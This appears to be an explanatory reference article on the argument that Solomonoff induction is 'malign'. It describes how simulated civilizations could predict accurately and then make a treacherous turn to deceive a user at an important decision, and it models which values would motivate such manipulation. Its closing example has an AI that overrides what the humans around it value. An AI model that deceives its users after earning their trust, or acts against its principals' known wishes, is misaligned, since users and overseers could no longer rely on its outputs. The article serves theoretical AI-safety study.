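# Which values would give a civilization reason to manipulate Solomonoff inductors in other universes

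## How a civilization inside a program could sway a Solomonoff inductor

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. A Solomonoff inductor takes a string of data, considers every computer program that could have produced it, and predicts what comes next by giving shorter programs more weight. Because the method assumes almost nothing about the data except that some program generates them, philosophers and computer scientists have studied it as a model of ideal scientific inference.

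In 2016 the theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction is vulnerable to manipulation by civilizations inside the programs it considers. Some very short programs compute whole universes, and some of those universes may contain civilizations. A civilization that understood its situation could make its program's predictions accurate until someone in another universe relied on them, and then make them misleading. This would use the civilization's own resources, but the effects would fall in a universe it can never visit, so whether any civilization would bother depends on what it values.

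### The universal prior

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is the probability assignment behind the method. It starts from a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. A program p with a length of |p| bits counts for 2^(−|p|), which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. (No program may be the beginning of another, a rule that keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.) The prior probability of a string x is the combined weight of the programs that print it:

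M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, the inductor compares the two ways in which the string could continue:

P(next bit is 1, given x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose only two programs fit the string 0101. One prints 01 over and over and is 10 bits long. The other prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s and is 14 bits long. (These lengths are invented, and a real Solomonoff inductor sums over infinitely many programs.) The first program is 4 bits shorter, so it has 2^4 = 16 times the weight, and the inductor assigns a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 0, the inductor permanently rules out the second program.

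If some program generates a sequence, the number of errors the inductor makes on it is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. This bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and an error at the one moment that matters counts the same as an error about a bit that nobody uses.

### A universe in a few bytes

The prior penalizes length and ignores running time, so very short programs that run for an immense time can have a lot of weight. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers an inductor that must predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. The last takes vastly longer to run but may still be the shortest, because the starting conditions of the universe are probably simpler to write down than the state of the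 Earth. This program also needs many bits to pick out one person's typing from everything else that happens.

Xu adds a fourth candidate, a program that computes a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours and report what the person types. Such an indirect program can be the shortest one that produces the right output. Xu compares this to a made-up version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quoted text. The shortest way to write nearly any program in it is to quote the ordinary Python version and add a command to run the quoted text.

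Xu roughly estimates how short such a program could be using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule takes as little as 6 bytes in some languages. Xu guesses 8 bytes for a starting pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligent life and 2 for instructions on which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8-byte guess is the least certain part, because it describes an 8-by-8 square of cells and nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to life. Even 1,000 bytes is far less than the million or more that Xu expects any program to need to match all the data behind an important decision.

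The civilization arises as the program runs, much as life arose on Earth. The program's code does not describe it, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

### Guessing the output channel

A program that computes a universe also has to print a prediction, which it reads from a part of that universe called the output channel. The channel might be a single cell sampled at a fixed interval, or the parity of the number of live cells. One of Xu's examples is a program that computes our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. People could set that program's output by moving iron. But the program takes many bits to describe, so it has very little weight, and a civilization serious about manipulating an inductor would look for simpler channels.

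The inhabitants cannot see what their program prints, but they can do physics. If their laws and starting conditions are simple, they know that a short program computes their universe. They can then list the ways of adding a read-out instruction to that program, from shortest to longest. Xu suggests that inhabitants of the Game of Life would expect cells alive at the start to be easier to single out than others, and a direct reading of a cell to be simpler than a reversed one.

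Timing is a difficulty because a channel read from the first step will have output a great deal before any civilization exists. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so an instruction to start reading at a late step adds few bits to the program. After ranking the candidate channels, the inhabitants can send the same message through many of them at once. If any of their guesses is right, they choose the output of a short program.

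The civilization's decisions affect what its program prints, and the inductor's prediction depends on what each program prints, so nothing has to travel between universes. The inductor's user does not need to run the program. Christiano has in mind people who reason about what the universal prior contains, and whose conclusions depend on what such civilizations would do.

### Matching the data, and the treacherous turn

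The civilization has to output the same bits that some actual user's instruments record, because the first mismatch with the user's data eliminates the program. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a possible user. People build an inductor and feed it the bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a person who will think in a sealed room for a year. The people outside want that person's answer sooner, so they ask the inductor to predict it, and they intend to act on the prediction.

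Christiano's 2016 post, quoted by nostalgebraist in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, describes how a civilization would find users like these. The civilization looks across "the universes we care about" for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision. It favours places where the user's version of the prior gives the civilization's own universe a lot of weight. Versions differ because program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The civilization then picks one of these places at random, giving more important ones a higher chance, and prints the bits it expects the user to observe, probably after simulating the place in detail.

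The civilization's program competes mainly with the program the user hopes for, which computes the user's own universe and reads the sensor. The hoped-for program has to specify which planet and device to read, and how the device's physical states encode 0 and 1. The civilization's program doesn't have to specify any of this, because its inhabitants find the sensor by investigation, which adds nothing to the program's length. But if they spread their effort evenly over N streams of data, each stream gets about 1/N of the program's weight, which is equivalent to making the program log₂ N bits longer, or about 20 bits for a million streams.

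A civilization therefore gains an advantage by ignoring every user who does not matter, and this advantage is known in the literature as the "anthropic update". Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given civilization, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, the civilization can concentrate its predictions by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

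If the program keeps matching the data, each new bit eliminates rivals and leaves the program's weight intact, so its share of the prediction grows. In a treacherous turn, the civilization predicts accurately until an important decision, then deviates to influence it. In the sealed-room case, it reproduces the sensor's bits faithfully until the people outside ask their question. Then, instead of the person's real answer, it prints a message designed to make the people outside do what it prefers. When the person comes out a year later, the real answer refutes the program and its weight falls to zero, but the people outside have already acted.

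According to Xu, the program specifies laws, a starting pattern and a channel, and the inhabitants themselves decide to predict correctly and then lie. The turn to lying doesn't make the program longer, because the program contains no instruction for it.

As an example of a decision worth influencing, Xu imagines a user who asks the inductor which program to write and run next. A civilization could supply a program that pursues the civilization's values, or one that recreates its members in the user's universe.

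This possibility is why Christiano, Xu and others call the universal prior "malign". In their sense, a prediction is malign when it serves someone else's ends instead of giving the user an honest forecast, even if the civilization behind it isn't cruel. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes the claim as one about adversaries inside the prior who might attack "acausally", meaning without any causal contact with their target. Wyeth used to doubt that this was an attack at all, reasoning that if a sound method of inference takes seriously that simulators may be about to interfere, the user should too, and nobody has been fooled. Wyeth has since given up part of that view.

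### The premises, and the one about motive

Christiano published the argument on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, under the title "What does the universal prior actually look like?" Xu restated it in October 2020 on the forum LessWrong, and claims no originality beyond fuller arguments and worked examples. Abram Demski, in *Malign prior arguments*, lists further contributions by Vlad Mikulik (2018), Charlie Steiner (2022) and David Matolcsi (2024). Xu's one-sentence version is that many programs contain agents with preferences, that these agents will try to influence the prior, and that they will succeed. At greater length, the argument needs six premises:

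1. Someone in a target universe relies on a Solomonoff inductor for an important decision.
2. Some short programs compute universes in which civilizations arise and gain wide control over their surroundings.
3. Such a civilization can work out its own physics and find likely output channels that it is able to control.
4. It can learn enough about target universes to reproduce the data that an inductor's user sees.
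5. At least some of these civilizations want to influence decisions in target universes, and want it enough to pay the cost.
6. The programs that contain them have a combined weight that rivals the weight of the programs that predict the same data honestly.

No computer can run a true Solomonoff inductor, because the universal prior is uncomputable, and nostalgebraist doubts that civilizations in computable universes could reason about its use well enough to influence it. The other premises are also disputed. Michael Cohen, for instance, rejects the third, arguing that the inhabitants have no way to learn how their universe's output works.

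Premise 5 concerns motive, since a civilization could have every ability the argument requires and still leave other universes alone. In his original post, Christiano says briefly that control over the prior could have many advantages for a civilization and might take very little effort. Xu suggests that civilizations would want resources in other universes. Within a single universe, more matter and energy help with almost any goal. But resources in another universe never reach the civilization that captured them, so they are valuable to it only if it cares about what they could be used to do there.

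A civilization would have to use computing power in its own universe to simulate other universes and their inductors. Xu counts this as a serious objection, since the same machines could produce things that the civilization values directly. The reply is that the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the civilization could influence many universes. That is a reason to act only for a civilization that already values what happens in those universes. Xu also notes that the argument does not need every civilization to be interested, because a single sufficiently simple universe would do, though how common such values are is then a separate question.

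In a 2021 exchange with Cohen, Christiano maintained that the comparison of program weights overwhelmingly favours the civilizations. His main uncertainty about the broader question was whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to manipulate an inductor. He added that the answer may depend on the inductor as well as on the civilization's values. If an inductor has little time to reason, its predictions may not depend on what such civilizations choose, and then even a civilization that cared intensely about the target universe would have no reason to act.

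## The test a set of values must pass

A civilization that can manipulate an inductor still has to compare the resources the attempt would use at home with what it expects to gain, by its own standards, in the target universe. This comparison is qualitative in the literature, so the numerical model below is this reference's own illustration.

Suppose a civilization can spend resources c in its own universe for a probability p of changing an important decision in a target universe. By the civilization's standards the change is an improvement of size D. The caring weight w is how much the civilization counts an outcome in the target universe relative to the same outcome at home. Acting pays only if

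w × p × D > the value lost at home by spending c

### What each term covers

The resources c include the computers that simulate other universes, the research into output channels, and the equipment that writes the message. Paul Christiano tells a story from inside such a civilization in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, part of the 2021 exchange with Michael Cohen. Its members put a billion billion years of effort into studying inductors elsewhere, then run extreme high-energy experiments and build enormous structures to control what their program prints. All of this takes a tiny fraction of such a large civilization's resources. The resources needed for the simulations are the hardest to predict. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu notes that the simulations need more resources if people's use of the inductor depends on precise details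 of their history, because the civilization must then reproduce that history very closely.

The value that c would have produced at home counts against acting. A commenter on Xu's post thinks that using computing power at home is almost always better, which in the model means that the right-hand side is nearly always larger. Whether it is larger depends on w, p and D.

The probability p is the chance that the attempt causes a change that would not have happened otherwise. Every step from finding a channel to the treacherous turn has to succeed, and the civilization has to know which prediction would serve its purposes. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist doubts that it could know this, since choosing a preferred output might require forecasting the user's world over an extremely long period. Attempts that backfire must be subtracted from p, so if 1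 percent of attempts succeed and 0.4 percent do equal harm, the figure to use is 0.006. The civilization also cannot improve its estimate by trial and error, because in Christiano's story it never learns whether an attempt succeeded.

D is the difference between two outcomes in the target universe, so it is zero if the user would have made the civilization's preferred decision anyway. D need not involve matter or energy. Xu speculates about civilizations that simply want to make good predictions. An accurate forecast is already a gain for them, so they don't need a treacherous turn, although Xu thinks they might want to make the user's universe more predictable.

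A caring weight of 1 means that the civilization counts an outcome in the target universe as much as the same outcome at home, and a weight of 0 means that it ignores outcomes there. The weight is separate from the probability that the target universe exists, so a civilization may be certain that the universe exists and still give it a weight of 0. The weight can also be greater than 1. In Christiano's story, for example, the inhabitants suspect that they exist in the imagination of someone reasoning about the universal prior, and that this person's universe may matter more than their own.

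Christiano's original post does not separate w from D. In the passage that nostalgebraist quotes, the civilization takes the places where someone uses the prior and weights them by "something like their importance to us". A place could be unimportant in this sense because little depends on the decision made there, or because the civilization hardly cares about that universe, and only the second reason depends solely on the civilization's values.

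### A worked example

Suppose value at home is linear in resources, so twice the resources are worth twice as much, and the whole home universe is worth 1. The attempt uses a millionth of the home universe's resources, so c = 0.000001 and the value lost is also 0.000001. Suppose also that p = 0.01 and that D = 0.5, which means the change would be worth half as much as the whole home universe if the civilization counted both universes equally.

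| Caring weight w | Expected gain, w × p × D | Value lost at home | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | No, at any price above zero |

The break-even weight is c / (p × D), which here is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A civilization that gives the target universe more weight than this has a reason to act.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth says the argument requires the civilization to care "very much" about influencing other universes. With the numbers above, caring very little would be enough. But if p were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the break-even weight would be 2, meaning the civilization would have to care twice as much about the target universe as about its own. People who disagree about how strong the motive must be may therefore be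 disagreeing about c and p.

Xu answers the objection about computing power by arguing that the civilization can use the same computing power to influence several targets, which lowers the required weight. The left-hand side then becomes a sum with one term for each target. With a weight of 0.0001 and three targets like the one in the example, the expected gain is 0.0000015, which exceeds c, so the civilization has reason to act. Dividing the program's weight among three streams of data reduces its weight on each by a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits, which hardly reduces p if the program has a large lead over its rivals. Wyeth also quotes a suggestion from Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, that a civilization could stop each simulation some time after intervening in it and reuse the computers for the next.

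Christiano also proposes that civilizations reduce their expected sacrifice by acting only with some small probability. Suppose many programs contain civilizations with the same values, and together these programs outweigh the honest ones by 10,000 to 1. If each civilization acts with a probability of 1 percent, the combined weight of the programs whose inhabitants act is about 100 times smaller, a loss of about 7 bits in Christiano's terms. These programs still outweigh the honest ones by about 100 to 1, so they control about 99 percent of the prediction. Each civilization's expected sacrifice falls by a factor of 100, while the gain that they all value hardly changes.

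Cohen objects that an aim that makes up 1 percent of what a goal-directed agent values does not take over its whole conduct 1 percent of the time. This is a good reason not to assume that a civilization will act at random on its minor interests. But the civilizations in the example use chance to reduce what they must sacrifice for something they already want, and a civilization with consistent goals could deliberately choose to do that. Its values would still have to pass the test with the smaller sacrifice.

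If a civilization gives no weight to other universes (w = 0), none of these savings helps, because the sum over any number of targets is still zero. The civilization will not spend even a trillionth of its resources on other universes.

### Why nothing gained elsewhere comes back

Xu writes that civilizations might try to influence the prior "to gain access to more resources in other universes". Resources are useful for almost any goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence, in which agents with different final goals want many of the same means. Xu plausibly argues from it that civilizations will expand within their own universe.

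The reasoning does not apply to a target universe, because nothing comes back from it. A civilization that wins control of a galaxy there cannot bring home its metal or energy, or read the results of calculations run on its computers.

In this phrase, Xu therefore assumes that the civilization values outcomes in the target universe for their own sake. Resources there are a means to those outcomes.

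A commenter asked Xu why agents inside the prior would care about our universe at all. Xu replied by asking whether the commenter wouldn't want to fill another universe with people living happy and fulfilling lives. Xu was appealing to the value of those lives and did not claim that they would benefit anyone in our own universe. When pressed, Xu agreed that other universes were not a high priority but said they were still on the list of priorities, and expected the same to be true for civilizations elsewhere.

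The one better motive the same commenter could think of was that influencing the prior might influence the simulation of one's own universe. If people in the target universe were running the civilization's world on a computer and could alter it, changing their decisions might bring benefits home. The civilization would count those benefits at full weight and would not need to care about the target universe. But this requires much more than the basic argument does. The user of an inductor need not run the civilization's program, and nobody can change what a given program outputs, since that is a mathematical fact. The user could at most run an altered copy, and whether a civilization should regard events in the copy as happening to itself again depends on its values. Another possible exception is trade without contact, in which a civilization promotes someone else's values in another universe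 in return for having its own promoted at home. That would need a partner who cares about what happens in other universes.

### Two paperclip maximizers

The paperclip maximizer is a standard example of a capable agent with a single arbitrary goal. Writers usually describe it as wanting as many paperclips as possible "in the universe", which leaves open whether paperclips in other universes count. One civilization with this goal might want paperclips to exist anywhere, while another might want them to exist in its own universe.

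The two civilizations behave alike in their own universes. Both turn planets into paperclips, and both protect themselves and resist changes to their goals because doing so leads to more paperclips. Both may work out that a short program computes their universe and that somebody in another universe is about to consult an inductor. The second civilization has no reason to act on this, since acting would use up a millionth of its paperclips and gain it none. The first has w = 1, so with the numbers above its expected gain is 0.005, or 5,000 times what it would give up. If the user asks the inductor which program to run next, the first civilization will try to supply one that makes paperclips.

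A civilization's behavior in its own universe is therefore poor evidence of whether it would manipulate an inductor in another. It might be ambitious, ruthless and in control of every star it can reach, and still have no interest in other universes. The argument that successful civilizations tend to expand supports the claim that some of them will have the means to influence the prior, but it doesn't show that they will have a reason to, because a paperclip maximizer that cares only about its own universe would expand just as fast as one that cares about others too.

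### The five dimensions of a value profile

The description "maximizes paperclips" is therefore too brief for the test. The test requires a value profile, which describes values along five dimensions: scope, weights, reference to self, returns to scale, and limits on means.

The scope of a set of values determines which universes have a caring weight above zero, and the two paperclip maximizers differ in scope. Universe-spanning values count outcomes in other computable universes for their own sake, while locally bounded values count only outcomes in a limited region, such as the civilization's own universe. Wyeth is describing universe-spanning values when he suggests that a civilization might interfere because it cares about all computable or mathematical universes.

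Some values give an agent nothing to gain in other universes, even though they aren't explicitly limited to one universe. In *Acausal trade*, which is about bargains between agents who have no contact, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to add nodes to a network in which each node has a name that all the others know. The nodes of a second network, built in another universe, would not be connected to the first in this way, so they would not make it any larger. D is therefore zero for this agent, whatever weight it gives to other universes.

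A civilization may care about every universe without caring about them equally, so weights are a separate matter from scope. In the worked example, the civilizations with weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 both count the target universe, but only one has a reason to act. Someone can be fairly sure what is good and much less sure how to distribute concern. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* expresses confidence that happiness matters but less certainty about the weights, and describes mathematical simplicity as an arbitrary basis for them.

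Many values refer to whoever holds them, as in "my survival" or "our descendants". Whether an event in another universe can satisfy such a value depends on what "my" and "our" cover. One commenter on Xu's post suggests that a civilization might want the user to create replicas of its members, and sees this as the same kind of desire as wanting to improve one's own chances of survival. On that view, D can be large. If survival means that these particular bodies continue to live, a replica elsewhere doesn't count, so D is zero.

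Returns to scale describe how much an additional unit of resources is worth to someone who already has a great many. In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a scientist tosses a coin to decide whether to start an AI with humane goals or one that maximizes paperclips. The question is whether the humane AI should make concessions to the paperclip maximizer, which never came to exist. According to a comment on the problem, humans would prefer a guaranteed 40 percent of the universe to an even chance of all of it, whereas the paperclip maximizer would presumably take the gamble, because its expected share of all possible paperclips would be 50 percent rather than 40.

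The last millionth of a universe is worth as much as any other millionth if returns are linear, but less if they diminish. With diminishing returns, the value lost at home is therefore smaller than in the example, and it may be close to zero for values that a finite amount of resources can satisfy. Xu expects civilizations in control of most of their universe to "get around to" their lower priorities, which fits diminishing returns, since a linear maximizer of local paperclips never finishes its first priority. Diminishing returns can also reduce D if the civilization counts what it has at home and what it would gain elsewhere towards a single total.

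The inequality assumes that the civilization will use any method whose expected benefit exceeds the value lost at home. Some values rule out certain methods altogether. A civilization that refuses to deceive, for instance, will not make a treacherous turn however large the expected benefit is. The preparations could also violate a civilization's rules. The civilization in Christiano's story simulates astronomical numbers of other civilizations to learn how they use inductors. If those simulations contain people who suffer, a civilization with a rule against creating such people could not begin the project. If it merely disliked their suffering, it would add that harm to the value lost at home, and a large enough gain could still outweigh the total.

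## Values that count what happens in other universes

Universe-spanning values give at least some weight to what happens in other universes. They need not be kind or wise. A civilization has such values if it wants every being in every universe to be happy, or to wear a hat.

### Universe-spanning and "universe-wide" values

Work on cooperation between distant agents uses similar terms, usually with different meanings. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that agents who can never meet may still benefit one another if they reason alike and care about each other's parts of reality. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any sufficiently large universe with many agents in it, including a single infinite space.

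Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* builds on this idea under its later name, "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Finnveden calls values "universe-wide" if someone who held them, and could have a big enough impact outside our light cone (the region our actions can physically affect), would choose between actions mainly by that impact. He adds that "multiverse-wide" would also be a fine name, but that caring about a spatially large universe is sufficient.

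Values that are universe-wide in Finnveden's sense are not sufficient to give a civilization reason to manipulate an inductor. A civilization with such values may care equally about every galaxy in its own space, including those it can never reach. But a different program computes the target universe, which has its own space and laws, and the civilization may give that universe no weight.

A civilization can also have a reason to manipulate an inductor without meeting Finnveden's condition. Suppose it values everything that could happen in all other universes combined at no more than a thousandth of its home universe. Effects elsewhere could then never dominate its choices. But an attempt with a 1 percent chance of winning the full thousandth has an expected gain of 0.00001 of the home universe's value, ten times the loss of 0.000001 in the earlier example. Finnveden thinks most people's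 values are probably a mixture of this general sort, with universe-wide concern as one component among several.

Finnveden also distinguishes universe-wide values from "universalist" ones, which many civilizations across the universe share. A wish for one's own survival could be universalist even if nobody who has it cares what happens in other universes.

### What different civilizations would want from the user

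*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a decision that almost any civilization that cares what happens in other universes would want to influence. Christiano had suggested that humanity could, as a last resort, use the universal prior to construct a utility function, a precise statement of goals, and let it control the entire future. Mark Xu expects civilizations inside the prior to care about this decision because it is so important, and thinks the resulting goals would probably come from one of their universes. If civilizations can trade without contact, Xu adds, the goals might include a fraction of human values.

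**Impartial concern for welfare.** A civilization that wants lives to go well, whoever lives them, would supply goals that fill the user's universe with good lives. How much detail this takes depends on its idea of a good life. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, is unsure whether reflection will lead to fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonism, or to complex ones that depend on accidents of human evolution. A civilization with complex values has to convey much more than a hedonistic one, which needs only to describe pleasure, and leaving something out could make the outcome much worse. Oesterheld discusses the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays one perfect experience forever. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would contain almost nothing of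 worth, but Oesterheld replies that repetitive happiness is still much better than a world full of suffering. If Oesterheld is right, a civilization could gain a good deal from an incomplete description of its values.

**Aversion to suffering.** A civilization that cares only about preventing suffering would supply goals that prevent it, and an empty universe might satisfy it completely. It gains nothing by influencing a user whose universe would have contained no suffering anyway, while a civilization that wants happy lives could still gain by having empty galaxies filled with them. The same decision can have a large D for the second civilization and a D of zero for the first. The first civilization's message might also be simpler. Finnveden observes that on some views a good future needs many specific things to go right, whereas suffering alone is enough to make a future bad.

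**Maximizing a substance or pattern.** A civilization that wants paperclips to exist anywhere would want the user's matter made into paperclips. In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a queen who wants only paperclips rules one universe and a king who wants only staples rules another, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Neither can help the other without an equal loss, because the same steel cannot go into both a staple and a paperclip. If both learned of an inductor in a third universe, they would want its user to do incompatible things. Xu considers the objection that such opposing efforts would cancel out, and replies that the simplest civilization may have most of the weight in a given version of the prior, and that civilizations with different values will often care about different decisions.

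Some civilizations in this group would have little use for the matter in an inductor user's universe. Oesterheld imagines a civilization of superb mathematicians who want to maximize interesting mathematical knowledge across the multiverse. Once one of them knows a result, reproducing it elsewhere adds nothing to that knowledge. They will probably find most of the interesting results themselves, so the user could offer them only discoveries they couldn't make.

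**Spreading one's own kind.** Xu finds it particularly interesting that civilizations might get us to run programs in which they "write themselves into existence", and so break into our universe. From here, they could influence inductors in still more universes. Xu is unsure how far this would go. The process might be powerful, but a universe with a longer program has exponentially less weight in the prior, so each universe they enter may add little.

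This is worthwhile only if what the user can create counts as the civilization's own kind. Oesterheld's "Namuhs" are a species with a flourishing civilization who care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies require slightly different laws of physics from ours, and simulated Namuhs or other approximations don't count for them. Nothing we could build would be a Namuh, so D is zero for every decision we might make.

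### Agents that value prediction itself

Xu speculates that some civilizations simply want to make good predictions. These civilizations could matter even for unimportant decisions. They too could concentrate on users whose version of the prior favours them, so in the long run they might predict better than other programs. Xu claims more generally that the programs that do best at any prediction task are disproportionately likely to contain agents who want to do well at it.

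A civilization that simply enjoys prediction could forecast the user's data on its own computers and keep the answer to itself. It has a reason to write the forecast into an output channel only if it wants inductors in other universes to be accurate, or wants them to use its forecasts. If it wants them to be accurate, it gains little where an honest program already predicts well. A civilization that wants its forecasts used gains even if the user would have received the same forecast without it.

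Xu does not know whether such a civilization would be malign. If it wanted a more predictable universe, it might steer us towards a uniform and repetitive future. But a lie that later data contradicted would eliminate its program and end its record of correct predictions. A civilization that values this record would do better to steer us with forecasts that come true because we act on them. Xu warns that guesses about the preferences of simulated agents are likely to contain errors. The idea is weaker than the argument about important decisions, in which civilizations with many different goals all have a reason to predict well.

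### How to divide concern among universes

There are infinitely many programs, so a civilization that cares about all computable universes has to decide how much weight to give each one. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai asks what the weights on possible worlds could mean. They might measure how real each world is, or all possible worlds might be real and the weights might measure "how much I care about each world". Dai finds it arbitrary which worlds would count as more real. On either view, a civilization deciding whether to act multiplies the value of what happens in each world by that world's weight.

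Dai points out that the weights cannot all be equal, though equal weights seem the fairest choice. If infinitely many universes each had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite. To keep the total finite, each equal weight would have to be zero. A civilization can still give equal weight to each universe on a finite list, such as the universes in which it has found someone using an inductor.

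**Weighting universes by simplicity** avoids this problem. If each universe has weight 2^−L, where L is the length of its program, the weights add up to at most 1. The universal prior uses the same formula. The civilization applies it to the user's universe to decide how much to care about it, while the inductor applies it to the civilization's program to decide what to predict.

Simplicity weights tend to weaken the motive for manipulation, because the civilizations with the most influence over an inductor have very short programs and the user's universe will often have a longer one. In the earlier example, acting was worthwhile only if w was above 1 in 5,000. If the program for the user's universe is 12 bits longer than the civilization's own, w is 1 in 4,096 and acting is worthwhile. At 13 bits, w is 1 in 8,192 and it is not. At 100 bits, w is less than 1 in 10^30. The civilization could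 try to influence many such universes at once, but it would have to divide its program's weight among them. Program lengths also depend on which universal machine the civilization uses to measure simplicity, so its values would have to include a choice of machine.

**Weights by perceived importance** can have the opposite effect. In Christiano's story from the 2021 exchange, the inhabitants discover that a Turing machine with only 22 states may describe their entire physics. They see nothing profound in this, because they think Turing machines are a product of how computer science happens to develop and that perhaps one civilization in a million uses something equivalent. The discovery strengthens their suspicion that they exist in the imagination of someone in a "more intrinsically meaningful/important universe". It therefore gives them a reason to care more about the user's universe, whereas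 with simplicity weights it would be a reason to care more about their own.

The following invented example shows how much the choice matters. A civilization has the resources to try to influence one of three universes, A, B or C. Its chance of success is 1 percent in each, and an attempt uses up a millionth of its home universe, as before. With equal weights, every universe, including its own, has a weight of 1. For the third method, the civilization considers C five times as important as its own universe, and A and B exactly as important as its own. The last three columns give w × D.

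| Target universe | Extra program length compared with home | D | Equal weights | Simplicity weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.0125** | 0.1 |
| B | 6 bits | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.0078 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | **1.0** |

With equal weights, the civilization targets B, where it can achieve the most. With simplicity weights it targets A, although it can achieve the least there, and with importance weights it targets C. In all nine cases, the expected gain is large enough to justify the attempt, so here the weights affect only which user the civilization tries to influence. But if C's program were one bit longer, the expected gain there under simplicity weights would be slightly too small, and the civilization would leave C's user alone even if it had no better target.

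A civilization that follows the procedure in Christiano's original post would instead choose at random, with better odds for more important places. If the odds were proportional to the figures in the table, a civilization using equal weights would choose B about 62 percent of the time, C 25 percent and A about 12 percent. Users in less favoured universes would still face some risk.

### Preferences over how programs run

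Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives a formal account of values that span universes. It treats a universe as a program and an agent's values as preferences about how programs run. The agent cares about a list of programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, each of which could run in various ways. An execution history is a complete record of one run. The agent's utility function U gives a single score to the whole list of histories, ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a history of P1, E2 is a history of P2, and so on.

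The agent is itself an algorithm, S, which receives an input X and has to choose an output Y. For each possible Y, it estimates how likely every list of histories would be if S returned Y. It then chooses the output with the highest expected score:

Y* = the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

P_Y is the agent's probability distribution given the choice of Y, and the sum runs over all possible lists. The choice can also affect programs that do not contain S, because it determines the answer of any algorithm that always gives the same answer as S. Dai calls such effects logical consequences. A civilization that manipulates Solomonoff inductors relies on the same kind of connection.

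If the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, Dai shows that U can be split into a weight for each program and a separate utility function for each:

U = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

Let P1 be the civilization's own universe, with a weight of 1, and let P2 be the target universe, with a weight of w2, which is the caring weight from the test. A civilization with locally bounded values gives every program except its own a weight of zero.

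Oesterheld's mathematicians do not fit this simpler formula, because how much they value a proof in one universe depends on whether they already have it in another. Describing what they want requires a utility function over the whole list.

Dai illustrates the theory with counterfactual mugging. A program runs once with a coin showing heads and once with it showing tails, and the agent starts each run with $100. In the heads run, it can give its $100 away. In the tails run, it receives $10,000 if a predictor concludes that it would have given the money away on heads. Suppose the predictor is always right and the agent weights the two runs equally. Paying leaves it with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 in both. An agent that cares about both runs therefore pays, even when it sees heads and knows it will get nothing back in that run.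 If it cared only about the heads run, it would keep the money. A civilization that uses up resources at home to change a decision in a target universe makes the same kind of sacrifice.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version of the theory, in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs and adopts the best one, rather than choosing outputs one at a time. It then follows that mapping whatever input arrives. A treacherous turn is easy to express as a mapping that assigns accurate predictions to nearly all inputs and a misleading one to the input that signals an important decision. The civilization adopts the mapping for its overall effect, so the accurate predictions need not be valuable in themselves.

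Dai leaves open two major problems: how to reason under uncertainty about mathematical facts, including what a program will do, and how to translate ordinary preferences into preferences about programs. A civilization that values happiness, for instance, would have to recognize happiness in the execution history of a universe with unfamiliar physics. Dai also suggests that a general theory should cover all mathematical structures by default, partly because we may have preferences about them whether or not they physically exist. Whether such preferences make sense is a separate question.

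### Nosy preferences

A nosy preference is a preference in one possible world about what happens in another. *Geometric UDT* uses the term "nosy neighbors" for such values and credits it to a researcher known as Diffractor. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, the later name for Dai's proposal. The essay discusses whether an AI that follows such a theory could learn what humans value.

In the essay's example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, and the AI's designers consider both equally likely. If humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth 0. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90 and one full of rainbows 0. The AI can find out which one humans value within three seconds of being switched on, but it chooses its policy using the odds it started with.

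Suppose that neither set of values is nosy, so each counts only what happens in the world where humans hold it. Finding out what humans want and making it is worth (100 + 90) / 2 = 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. Now suppose that both are nosy, so that people who value rainbows want them just as much in the world where humans value puppies, and vice versa. Finding out is still worth 95, but always making rainbows is now worth (100 + 100) / 2 = 100, so the AI makes rainbows even after learning that the humans around it want puppies.

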